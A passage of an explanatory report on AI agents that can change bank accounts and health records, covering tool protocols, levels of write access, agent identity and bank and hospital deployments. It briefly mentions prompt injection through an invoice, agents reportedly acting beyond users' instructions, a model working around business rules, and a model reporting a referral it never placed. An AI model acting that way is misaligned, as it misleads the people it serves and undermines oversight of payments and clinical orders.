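# AI agents that can change bank accounts and patient records: prompt injection, excessive agency and assurance

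## What it means for an AI agent to write to a bank account or a patient record

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. While a chatbot stops after producing a reply, an agent can also call other software, read the result, and continue until the task is complete. Banks and health systems have begun to connect agents to the systems that hold balances, payments, prescriptions and clinical notes. Some of these agents only look up records, but others can change them, so a mistake may send a payment out of an account or put a wrong dose on a patient's medication list.

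A bank holds its accounts and ledger in a core banking system, the software that posts transactions to them. A customer's balance changes only when this software posts an entry. The clinic's counterpart is the electronic health record (EHR), which holds each patient's notes, results, medications and orders. Staff act on what it contains. A nurse who gives a drug at night is generally going by the record, and may have no practical way to tell whether a physician or a program wrote the entry.

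### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model produces only text. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply its arguments for other software to carry out. To test models on clinic work, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, built a simple loop in roughly 300 lines of code. On each turn, their program sends the model the task, the history so far and a description of every available tool. If the model answers with a tool call, the program runs it and adds the result to the history. Otherwise, the program takes the text as the final answer and stops. It also stops after 100 turns, or earlier if the model gets stuck repeating itself. The tasks needed 27 tool calls on average.

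Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools to a model and letting it call them. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connection that every new data source had required. The owner of a system runs a server that publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The agent's software fetches the list, passes it to the model, and forwards whatever calls the model makes.

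The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own interpretation of the situation. The specification requires ("must") servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but only recommends ("should") that a human be able to refuse a call. A bank can therefore comply with the standard without anyone checking a payment before it goes out.

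If a server rejects a call because a date is in the wrong format or the call breaks a business rule, the agent's software should pass the reason back to the model so that it can adjust the arguments and retry. This is useful for fixing a date but more awkward for a business rule, because the model may try to find a way around the rule.

### Paying an invoice

For example, the owner of a small firm might ask her bank's AI assistant to pay the latest invoice from her joiner. The model first calls a tool that fetches the invoice, and the text is added to the conversation history. It shows that £1,840 is due on Friday and gives the joiner's account details. A second call lists the firm's saved payees, and a third returns the balance. The model then outputs a call to a payment tool with four arguments: the account to debit, the payee, the amount and a reference.

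Up to this point nothing in the bank has changed. The bank's server checks that the arguments are well formed and that the caller has the right to use the account, then passes the request to the payment service. The core banking system posts a debit to the firm's account, and the payment goes out to the joiner's bank. A payment reference comes back to the model, which reports to the owner that the bill is paid. If the amount was wrong, the bank can correct its own ledger with another entry. It cannot correct the ledger of the joiner's bank, so getting the money back depends on someone else's cooperation.

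The amount came from a document that an outsider wrote, not from the owner. Such a document can contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

### Renewing a medication

Software reads and writes health records through FHIR, a standard format and interface. FHIR divides the record into typed pieces called resources: a Patient, an Observation for a laboratory result, a MedicationRequest for a medication order. In the specification that the standards body HL7 publishes, a GET request reads a resource and a POST request creates one. PUT replaces an existing resource, PATCH edits part of it, and DELETE removes it from searches. The operator of each server chooses which of these to allow and for which types. (The verbs are only a rough guide to what an agent can change, because a POST can also carry a search.)

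Suppose a patient writes through the clinic's portal that she is running out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure tablet, and the clinic's agent picks up the message. The model sends GET requests for her details, her active medication orders, and her recent kidney and potassium results. It then sends a POST request that creates a MedicationRequest. In Liu and colleagues' environment, the main arguments of that call are the patient, medication, dose and frequency. The server stores the order, assigns it an identifier, and returns the code for "created" with the new resource's address. Anyone who later opens the chart can find the order.

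Their agents had nine search tools, four tools that create something (medication orders, orders for tests and referrals, appointments, messages) and one that saves a file, but none that edits or deletes. An agent with these tools can renew the lisinopril by adding a second order, but it cannot close the first, and a patient with two live orders for the same tablet may end up with a double supply. Closing the old order would take a PUT or a PATCH, which is risky because a physician may have changed the order after the agent read it. FHIR lets the client attach the version number it read, so that the server refuses the change if that number is out of date. But HL7 does not require servers to keep version numbers, and many older systems don't.

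As with the invoice, the request leaves most of the stored change unstated. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem in its test of clinical assistants, which uses 324 simulated encounters. In the writing tasks, the model has to infer the parameters of the FHIR write from the conversation so far, and the physician's request can be as brief as "given all this". The physician has then authorised only a sentence, and the model fills in the record fields that the sentence doesn't specify.

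Models also fail in the opposite direction, by describing a change without making it. In one run reported by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency. The model included an urgent cardiology referral in its written plan but never created the order, so a reader of the plan would have assumed that the referral was on its way. Failures in carrying out an action made up 18.8% of all failed checkpoints, averaged over 12 models, and most of these were of this kind in the two models that the team examined closely. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

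### Five levels of write access

Write access is the ability to cause a lasting change in a system of record, directly or by preparing a change that someone else releases. It comes in degrees:

| Level | Bank assistant | Clinic agent | Last step before the stored change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Looks up the invoice and the balance | Reads the medication list and the results | No change follows |
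| 2. Draft text | Writes out the payment details in the chat | Suggests a renewal in a separate window | A person enters the change by hand |
| 3. Prepared action | Fills in the payment | Fills in the order | A person approves or signs |
| 4. Execution within preset limits | Pays saved payees up to £500 a day | Renews listed medicines at an unchanged dose | Software checks the limits |
| 5. Execution without review | Pays any invoice | Creates any order | None |

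Write access begins at level 3. A person makes the final decision at both levels 2 and 3, but at level 2 she types in each field herself, so she has seen every value at least once. At level 3 she commits all the values with a single click, including any she did not read.

MCP now has a standard way to build the third level. In the July 2026 release, which the maintainers describe in Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can answer a tool call with a request for confirmation, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The server has to trust that the client's software asked a person. According to an opinion piece in Observer from Sygnum, a bank with its own agent projects, finance already has products at the two middle levels: Stripe lets an agent request a payment that a person then approves, and Robinhood limits an agent's trades to funds that the customer has set aside.

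The levels apply to individual actions, and one agent usually acts at several of them. The assistant that pays the joiner might read statements at level 1 and prepare payments at level 3. A tool's name is not enough to determine the level. The same POST of a FHIR medication order can create a draft that waits for a signature or an active order, depending on the order's status field.

Adding a beneficiary (a saved payee) is a harder case. It is a write by the definition above, because it changes the bank's stored data, but it moves no money, so a designer who thinks of write access as the power to move money might let the assistant do it without review. More importantly, it changes what the assistant's other permissions allow. Suppose the assistant may pay saved payees up to £500 a day without asking. That limit is tolerable because the owner chose the payees. If the assistant can also add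 payees without review, it can pay up to £500 a day to anyone. Neither permission looks alarming by itself, so a system can drift into excessive agency, meaning that the agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. A sensible rule would be to check a new payee as strictly as the largest payment the assistant could then make to it. A similar problem arises in the clinic, where deleting an allergy from a chart prescribes nothing but can remove the warning that would have stopped a later order.

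The draft note is hard to classify for a different reason. Its level depends on where the draft sits and who can open it. If it sits in a separate window and the physician has to transfer it to the record, it is draft text (level 2), since writing it changes nobody's treatment, although copying and pasting it takes almost no effort. If it sits in the EHR awaiting signature, it is a prepared action (level 3), because one click makes it part of the record, where the next clinician will read it as a colleague's findings. If colleagues can open the draft before anyone signs it, level 3 understates its effect, because the text can influence care without being released.

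### Whose identity the agent uses

The level sets how far an agent can go with an action, and the credential sent with each request determines which accounts or patients it can act on. FHIR's interface does not itself cover authentication, authorisation or audit, so the POST that renews the lisinopril looks the same whoever sends it. The credential determines whether the server accepts the request and whose name goes into the log. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it can also determine which tools the model can choose from, because the protocol lets a server limit its list to tools that the caller's permissions cover.

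The easiest arrangement is for the agent to work inside the customer's banking session or under the clinician's login. OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program act on a person's account without that person's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this arrangement impersonation, meaning that the agent has the person's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from the person there. Unless someone narrows the credential, the agent can reach every account the customer can, or open every chart the clinician can. The credential can be limited in scope, in time or to a single use, but the log still records the agent's actions under the person's name. An order the clinician typed and one she never saw therefore produce identical entries, so the log is of little help to her in a dispute or to anyone investigating what went wrong.

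A service account is a credential that belongs to a piece of software. When an agent uses one, the log shows that a program made the change, but it may not show which of forty clinicians asked for it. The breadth of the account's access is often a worse problem. Because one account serves everybody, it tends to accumulate every permission that anybody needs, so an agent working on a task for one patient can open another patient's chart unless other code prevents it.

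The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity and have people delegate to it. The standard by Jones and colleagues provides for a token that names both the person whose rights are being used and the actor using them. The log can then record that the agent created the order on behalf of a particular physician, and the clinic can withdraw the agent's access without locking her out. The standard also lets a program exchange a broad token for one that works only at a single back-end service. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute. If the agent had its own identity but no delegation, the log would name the agent but not the person it acted for.

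Delegation looks like the right answer for both running examples, but the standards for doing it uniformly are unfinished. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, that existing specifications supply the building blocks but no consistent way to record who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. As a result, the owner's name or the agent's can be lost when a payment request passes from the assistant through an MCP server to the payment service.

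In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the American standards agency, ask the public how to solve several basic problems. One is how to establish least privilege, meaning only the permissions the current task requires, for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Another is how to bind an agent's action to a human authorisation so that no one can later deny it. NIST has since released a summary of the replies and is still taking comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In the meantime, each bank and clinic decides how to configure its own records, including, for a clinic, whether the entry for a renewed prescription names the physician, the agent or both.

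## What banks allow agents to do with accounts

A bank can build an agent into its own app, or a customer can bring one made by another company. Banks treated the two very differently in 2026. Starling, a British app-based bank, lets its own agent prepare payments and move money between a customer's savings pots, while several of the largest American banks won't let an outside agent move any money. Most public descriptions of these agents come from the firms that run or sell them, and the descriptions tend to be clearer about what an agent does than about who approves each step.

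### Starling Assistant

Starling released its assistant to personal account holders on 20 March 2026. Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK's first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) gives the example of a customer who needs £500 for a trip to Paris. She asks the assistant to work out the monthly saving and set up automatic transfers to a Space, Starling's term for a separate pot inside the account. She can also have it divide her pay between Spaces for groceries, bills and travel each payday. The announcement mentions "organising bill payments" too, but its examples involving bills only show the assistant setting money aside and counting upcoming direct debits, not paying a bill.

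These transfers are writes, but it is less clear who approves them. The announcement doesn't mention a confirmation step, and The Paypers (2026), a trade publication on payments, reported that the assistant carries out tasks directly within the account. If the customer's request is the only approval, the assistant works at level 4 (execution within preset limits), and the limit is that the money stays in her own Spaces. If the app shows her each transfer and waits for her approval, the assistant works at level 3 (a prepared action). Either way, a mistake does little damage because she can move the money back. But a recurring transfer repeats after a single instruction, so a wrong amount could leave too little for her direct debits several months in a row.

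The business version, released in August, leaves more decisions to the model. Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026) gives the example of an owner who tells the assistant to put 20% of last month's earnings aside for VAT, the British sales tax. The assistant calculates the sum from the account's history and transfers it to a Space. The owner has chosen only the percentage, so the assistant has to decide which incoming payments count as earnings and exclude those that aren't income, such as a bank loan or a supplier's refund.

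Starling added a human step for payments to other people. In November, The Paypers (2026) reported that personal and joint account holders would be able to tell the assistant to pay a tradesperson or a relative. The assistant prepares the payment and the customer releases it by tapping the screen, which puts the feature at level 3. Starling plans to offer it to all retail customers by the end of 2026. Small businesses are due to get a version in which the owner uploads a picture of a bill and tells the assistant to pay it, which closely matches the case of the joiner's invoice. The owner's tap will then be the last check on the payment details, and its value depends on whether she reads them.

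The same assistant can also question a payment. According to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches AI Scam Intelligence agent*, if a customer mentions sending £3,000 for a new partner's flight, the assistant asks how they met and why the partner can't pay. If her answers fit a known fraud pattern, it recommends speaking to the bank's support team. This function is at level 1 because it changes nothing in the account, though it may change what the customer does. An earlier version reportedly raised customers' cancellation rate for suspicious marketplace payments by 300%, but no baseline is given, so the original rate could have been very low.

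### Agents that banks buy

Other banks buy their agents. Backbase, a Dutch company that sells banking software, made its Conversational Banking product generally available in October 2026. According to the company, as reported by The Paypers, customers describe what they need and the agent turns the request into banking actions, such as blocking and replacing a lost card or checking a payment. Each bank decides which tools the agent can use and where a human has to approve. Customers must explicitly confirm "consequential" requests.

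One product can therefore operate at several levels. Checking a payment is level 1, and anything the customer has to confirm is level 3. Blocking a card could reasonably run at level 4, because a mistaken block would at worst leave the customer unable to pay in a shop. Replacing a card needs more care, because if the bank also let the agent change the customer's postal address without review, the agent could send a working card to a stranger. Permission to add payees similarly widens what an agent can do with permission to make payments. Backbase's description doesn't specify which requests count as consequential, so a bank has to work through such combinations itself.

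Backbase claims that more than ten banks run the product in production. It says that at one of South Africa's four largest banks, the system has handled 22 million customer interactions, and "self-service containment", which usually means the share of enquiries that end without a member of staff stepping in, has risen from 20% to 70%. These are a vendor's figures for its own product. The 22 million includes balance enquiries as well as card replacements, so it gives little idea of how often the agent changed an account. When Backbase (2026) announced in June that it was buying Kasisto, another maker of banking agents, it described most banks' agents as answering questions "without resolving work". Backbase had a commercial interest in saying this, but the remark is a reason not to assume that every deployed agent can change accounts.

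Back-office agents do work that customers don't see. In February 2026 The Paypers reported that b1BANK, an American bank, would use Covecta's agents in its deposit and loan operations. The agents check files against the bank's policies and produce findings with references, which operations and risk staff then review. Their first task is post-close review, which means checking loan files after the loans have closed. As described, the agents are at level 2 because they produce draft text. They would reach level 3 if a reviewer's click also posted the finding to the loan system. b1BANK expected to go live within eight weeks of signing, but that plan doesn't show that the system is running. Covecta also claims a 50% productivity gain among its British clients, which is the vendor's own figure.

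Larger banks are working on similar tools. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes Goldman Sachs partnering with Anthropic to develop agents for transaction accounting and client vetting. Morgan Stanley was preparing agents that send its financial advisers reminders and recommendations about their clients. The 51% in the title comes from a KPMG survey in June. PYMNTS doesn't give the number of banks surveyed, and KPMG advises banks on this subject. More importantly, the figure can't show how many banks have granted write access, because an agent that drafts memos and an agent that pays invoices both count as a pilot.

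### Why large American banks refuse outside agents

Meta released Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September 2026. Some bank customers had been giving agents their usernames and passwords. In October, several large firms announced how they would respond.

JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab all limit outside agents to level 1. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told analysts that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts. Customers can still share read-only data such as balances through open-banking connectors like Plaid, according to The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Citigroup also forbids outside agents to log in or transact but allows limited reading through certain connectors. Schwab blocks agents that try to log in as clients, and is developing an MCP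 connection that would let an outside model retrieve balances and research but not move money.

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) groups Bank of America with these three, but its position is more open to change. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) describes a limit that will last while the bank works out who is liable for a payment that an agent authorised. The bank wants a human to approve money leaving an account, which is compatible with level 3, where a customer's own agent would fill in the payment and the customer would release it.

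Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk under terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, and it treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. An agent that logs in with the customer's password has the customer's permissions and no separate limits. Of these arrangements, this comes closest to level 5, execution without review, although the account's ordinary security checks still apply. JPMorgan forbids such agents, but its terms from 1 January 2027 include a similar rule. This is probably because a bank can block only the agents it recognises, and the new terms cover the rest.

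The banks' first security concern is impersonation, because an agent that logs in as the customer leaves no record of its own. Their other concerns, according to the National Law Review, include agents that exceed a spending limit or change the recipient of a payment, and fraudsters who steer an agent through prompt injection. In Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*, Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said, "We can't control it, the client can't control it," and asked who would be liable if something went wrong. Danny Lohrfink of Wealth.com said in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that a wire transfer cannot be undone.

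There is little public evidence of harm so far. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* summarises Axios reports that some agents had contacted bank call centres or appeared to act beyond their users' instructions, but notes that these reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. A spokesperson for Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, told Axios that the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Wurster put Schwab's blocks at ten to twenty a week for the major agents, a small number for a firm with $13.3 trillion in client assets. However, that count excludes any agents that Schwab mistook for clients, and the security argument is about those undetected agents.

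Banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out. Torsten Sløk, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that AI assistants could move idle cash into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%, while the average American checking account pays about 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. The Paypers estimates that paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. However, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) quotes Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, calling this concern "completely overdone" because customers can already switch to a higher rate online quickly.

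The banks' commercial motive is a reason to read their statements with some suspicion, but it doesn't make their security argument wrong. An agent with a stolen or misused password is dangerous whatever the bank earns on deposits. JPMorgan is building its own cash sweep, Smart Cash, so it evidently doesn't object to software that moves idle money. Either security or profit could explain this, because an in-house tool runs under the bank's controls and lets the bank choose where the cash can go. A better test of the banks' motives will be whether they offer outside agents a narrow, separately identified way to make payments once they have settled who is liable.

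### Robinhood's separate account for agents

The American broker Robinhood lets customers connect agents of their own choosing to its MCP servers, which it announced on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). The customer opens a dedicated account and puts money into it, and the agent can trade only with that money. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time.

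Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools from the product's early months. Eight look something up or simulate an order, one places stock orders, and one cancels them. None moves cash between accounts, and an agent that could top up its own account would have no real limit. According to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from featured partners, Robinhood has since added options and crypto, but agents still can't transfer crypto.

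The separation applies only to trading. A connected agent can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. It can also trade without confirmation if she has told it to. Trading is then at level 4, with her deposit as the limit. In September Robinhood added agents that run inside its own app and ask for approval by default. Finder reports that the approval feature for outside agents has not yet reached every customer. To approve each trade, a customer without it has to rely on the agent, or the software it runs in, to ask her.

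Robinhood also offers a credit card for agents, which is closer to a bank payment because the money goes to someone else. The agent gets a virtual card with a spending limit that only the customer can change. The customer also chooses whether each purchase needs her approval, which determines whether the card works at level 3 or level 4.

Part of the company's argument is that direct access replaces the workarounds and unofficial connections that customers would otherwise use. Abhishek Fatehpuria of Robinhood told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted early adopters to bring their own tools so that it could learn from them. The Sygnum author argues in Observer that customers' agents will "route around" any institution that doesn't offer them safe, permissioned tools. Sygnum builds such tools, so it has an interest in this being true.

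Robinhood's design addresses much of the banks' security argument. The agent doesn't need the customer's password, and it trades in a separate account, where it can lose no more than the customer put in. The customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders, and Robinhood disclaims any control, supervision or audit of outside agents. Robinhood promises in the same announcement that support staff can review exactly what a customer asked an agent to do, but it is hard to see how they could when the conversation took place on another company's system.

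The design doesn't carry over directly to a current account. A bad stock trade usually leaves the customer with something she can sell, while a mistaken bank transfer sends her money to someone else. A bank could still copy the card arrangement by giving the agent a small separate balance and having the customer approve each new payee.

According to Finder, Robinhood reported that about 200,000 customers had opened agent accounts, which had generated more than $1.6 billion in trades. That averages about $8,000 of trading per account, but the deposits at risk may be much smaller because the same dollars count again each time an agent reinvests them. Among the people PYMNTS calls "AI power users", 37% rely on AI more than on anything else to handle their money. This figure doesn't represent bank customers in general, because the group was selected for heavy AI use, and it may include people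 who manage their finances with AI without giving it access to an account.

### Deployments by level

Some newer projects are hard to classify. Wurster's *CEO's Note* (2026) lists Schwab's own assistant, Charley, among the year's launches. Charley can perform certain administrative tasks for customers, but Schwab hasn't made clear publicly which changes a client has to confirm. PYMNTS's *Starling Founder Launches Agentic AI-Focused Bank Lockwood* (2026) reported in November that Starling's founder, Anne Boden, was starting an AI-focused bank, which is too new to classify.

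| Level | Deployment | What the agent can change | Who releases the change | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside agents at JPMorgan and Citigroup | Nothing | No change follows | Both banks, via The National Law Review |
| 1 | Outside agents at Schwab (connection in development) | Nothing | No change follows | Schwab, via Pan |
| 1 | Starling's scam questions | Nothing | No change follows | The Paypers |
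| 2 | Covecta's agents at b1BANK (announced) | Draft findings on deposit and loan files | Staff review the findings | Both companies, via The Paypers |
| 3 | Starling voice payments (rolling out) | Payments to other people | Customer, with a tap | Starling, via The Paypers |
| 1 to 4, set by each bank | Backbase's Conversational Banking | Cards, service requests | Customer, if the request is consequential | Vendor, via The Paypers |
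| 3 or 4 | Starling savings and VAT transfers | Balances of the customer's own Spaces | Customer's instruction; further confirmation unclear | Starling Bank |
| 3 or 4 | Robinhood credit card for agents | Purchases up to the card's limit | Customer or preset limit, as she chooses | Robinhood |
| 3 or 4 | Robinhood trading account for agents | Investments in the separate account | Customer, or nobody if she has waived approval | Robinhood |
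| Close to 5 | Outside agents at Wells Fargo | Potentially whatever the customer's login allows | No separate release for agents in the terms | Bank's terms, via The National Law Review |

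## What health systems allow agents to do with patient records

Health systems let agents prepare notes and orders in the patient record, but a clinician usually has to sign them before they take effect. Agents that act without review mostly do administrative work, such as moving appointments or sorting IT support requests. A physician who signs a medication order is deciding what someone else will take, unlike a Starling bank customer who approves a payment of her own money.

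### Oracle's Clinical AI Agent

Oracle Health sells an add-on to its EHR, the Clinical AI Agent, that listens to a visit and drafts the physician's note, which the industry calls ambient listening. In February 2026, the agent also began drafting orders for customers in the United States. Oracle (2026) lists laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions, and follow-up appointments. *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*, a report in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, adds referrals. Physicians review and approve the drafts, so the agent works at level 3 (a prepared action).

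When a physician tells her patient "let's keep you on the lisinopril", Oracle's agent fills in the rest of the order. It infers the likely dose, frequency and pharmacy from the patient's earlier orders, the physician's list of favourites and the organisation's ordering preferences, according to HLTH (2026), a conference organiser that also publishes industry news. Past habits are a sensible guide for a routine renewal, but not when the physician has just decided to change the treatment, for example by halving the dose after a bad kidney result. She could easily miss the mistake in a draft with the old dose because it would look familiar.

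Oracle's user guides give more detail on signing in a related tool, Ask Oracle, a box in the EHR where a clinician speaks or types a request. Oracle doesn't state that the Clinical AI Agent's drafts follow the same route. *Search for and Add an Order* explains that if she says "Order Lipitor 40 mg oral tablet", the software searches for the order and puts the top result in a panel of unsigned orders. She can replace it if it is wrong. Renewals go to the same panel. According to *Renew a Prescription from the Draft Order Page*, the clinician deals with any interaction warnings, completes missing details and selects "Sign" before the patient's order list changes. For the lisinopril, this is safer than the bare POST request described earlier because the EHR updates the patient's orders to reflect the renewal instead of adding a second order.

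One approval can cover many orders, though. A clinician can ask Oracle's tool to "renew all maintenance medications", and the release notes in Oracle's *Medications and Orders 26.04.01* list a new ability to place several orders with a single request. Oracle's *Sign Multiple Orders* describes a checkbox that selects every order on the page and a "Sign All" button. Instead of using the button, the clinician can tell Ask Oracle to sign everything in the panel. This is still level 3, but the assistant that prepared the orders then also carries out the signing, and the only human check is the clinician's reading of the panel beforehand.

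Oracle has since extended the agent to other parts of the record. In March, the agent began drafting notes for emergency and inpatient care, where each day's draft can draw on previous days' notes, according to Oracle. An error in a note that a physician signs on Monday can therefore carry over into Tuesday's draft. In August, Oracle (2026) added suggested billing codes, which clinicians confirm before submission, and repeated that clinicians are responsible for signing all documentation. A version for hospital nurses followed in September. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* reports that nurses can complete structured fields by voice in near real time, but it is less clear whether they must confirm each value before the system stores it.

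Oracle's evidence is mostly about time. It claimed to have saved doctors 200,000 hours by February and more than 400,000 by August. Mboizi (2026), in *Oracle Expands Health Clinical AI Agent With Coding and Chart Review*, points out that the company did not disclose how it calculated the later figure or whether anyone had independently verified it. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the drafts are accurate. A hospital would also want to know how often physicians correct a dose or discard an order, but Oracle's announcements don't give those rates.

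### Epic's AI Charting

Epic is the largest vendor of hospital records software, which holds the records of more than 325 million of its customers' patients. It released AI Charting the same week that Oracle released order drafting. AI Charting listens to the visit, drafts the note and "queues up orders based on the conversation", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, which relays Epic's announcement.

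The word "queues" could mean that an order waits for a signature or that it waits for software to carry it out. The first is much more likely, and the same article also describes the feature as suggesting orders. Chart with Art appears to be the same product under a newer name. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (August 2026) describes it as drafting the note and preparing other documentation for the clinician to review. This puts both the note and the orders at level 3, although Epic's public descriptions are less explicit than Oracle's about who signs an order.

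By August, Chart with Art was in use in more than 70 specialties, and 11 health systems were using it for bedside nursing. Like Oracle's figures, these measure adoption, not accuracy. Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* (2026) reports a more informative figure for Penny, Epic's billing assistant. At Summit Health, staff accept 92% of its responses for medication prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval) without edits. The rate could be high because the drafts are good or because staff read them hurriedly, so it doesn't show how much the human check contributes.

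### Epic's Agent Factory

Epic's Agent Factory is a platform that lets health systems build, run and monitor their own agents without writing code. Epic announced it in March 2026 as a way to create agents that "reason and act across workflows". Early adopters were using it by August, and Epic planned a wide release for 2027. A health system can adapt one of Epic's 120 existing AI features or make an agent and share it with others. One platform could therefore host agents at several levels, as with Backbase's product for banks.

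The early agents are more modest than the announcement. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) calls them autonomous, but most of them read a chart and write a summary:

- At Advocate Health, an agent reviews a patient's history, medications and progress notes for pharmacists who are verifying medication orders.
- At ECU Health in North Carolina, one agent summarises charts for the nurses who handle patient transfers, and another does so for discharge planning.

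These agents are at level 1 because they change nothing in the record. Advocate also uses agents for parts of infusion scheduling and for messages to patients through MyChart, Epic's patient portal. The scheduling and messaging agents do make changes, and they could be at level 3 or 4 depending on whether staff approve each appointment and message. A message can affect treatment without changing the medication list, for instance if it tells a patient to stop the wrong tablet before an infusion.

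The pharmacy agent also deserves more caution than its level suggests. A pharmacist verifies orders to catch the physician's mistakes. If the agent's summary leaves out an old drug reaction, she may approve an order she would have stopped after reading the full chart. The risk grows if an ambient agent drafted the order, because software has then shaped both the order and the information the pharmacist uses to check it.

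ECU Health says that its transfer agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has produced no hallucinations (invented statements) since deployment. Checking for hallucinations would require someone to compare the summaries with the full charts, which is the work the agent is supposed to save. The claim also doesn't cover omissions. When users complained that the discharge summaries were too long, ECU changed the agent's instructions and satisfaction improved, but shorter summaries leave more out.

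### ChatGPT's connection to Epic

An outside company's agent can also read Epic records. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced this connection for ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version OpenAI sells to health organisations. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, or which recent results to look at before an appointment. ChatGPT answers from the chart and cites the entries it used.

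The connection is at level 1. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes it as "currently read-only" and states that it cannot update records, place orders or message patients. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* also reports, citing the company, that nothing goes back into the patient record. The word "currently" does not rule out write access later.

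The hospital's Epic team decides which types of FHIR data the connection can reach, and each clinician signs in with their own Epic account. The connection then gets read-only access through OAuth. The agent can open the charts that the clinician can open, but if the model tried to create a medication order, Epic's server should refuse the request, so the limit doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

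Despite the read-only rule, a clinician can paste an answer from ChatGPT into a note, which makes ChatGPT a level 2 tool (draft text) in practice. Hospitals can also connect the same workspace to Slack, Google Drive and other systems. The rule covers only Epic, so a hospital has to check separately whether any of these other connections could send or store what ChatGPT read in a chart.

OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 clinical uses. About 39 ratings were not "safe", and the risk of using the tool to review medications depends heavily on how serious those cases were. UCSF Health, the pilot partner, says it is still working with frontline teams to validate the connection.

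### Appointments, call centres and IT tickets

Outside clinical care, agents already complete tasks by themselves. Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, told Becker's Hospital Review that an agent sorts all of its incoming IT tickets. The agent handled more than 150,000 tickets in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours. Another tool has resolved about 35,000 employees' human resources questions without anyone opening a case. In the call centre, agents cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. This is level 4 (execution within preset limits), assuming the agents can do only these few things. The IT and human resources tools need no access to patient records.

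Patients can also change appointments through Emmie, Epic's assistant for patients. Patients at Ochsner Health have used it to reschedule more than 14,900 appointments, which Epic says saved almost 750 hours of staff time. That is about three minutes per appointment, a plausible length for the phone call it replaced. Emmie also lets patients pay bills and set up payment plans, so an agent in a patient portal can move money too. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether patients have to confirm each change on screen.

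The main argument for these agents is that health systems don't have enough staff. HonorHealth, in Arizona, uses agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery. Its chief transformation officer, Jim Whitfill, reports that patients accepted them surprisingly well and that the same staff can now care for more people, although HonorHealth isn't yet extending the agents to other departments. An article from the American Medical Association describes an outreach agent for colonoscopies that reduced no-shows and cancellations by 40% in 30 days. That is a real benefit to patients, although 30 days is a short period.

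At Epic's August meeting, Carl Dvorak, the president of Epic International, urged health systems to move faster because patients are already turning to AI tools and may stop trusting their doctors as the main source of medical information. Epic sells the tools he was recommending. Oracle has been slower with administrative work, and its product page still describes insurance checks and patient registration as planned.

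Administrative changes can still do harm. If an agent cancels the wrong infusion, the patient's treatment is delayed, and someone else may take the slot before anyone notices. A hospital could reduce this risk by letting the agent move routine check-ups but sending any treatment cancellation to staff.

### Why executives withhold clinical autonomy

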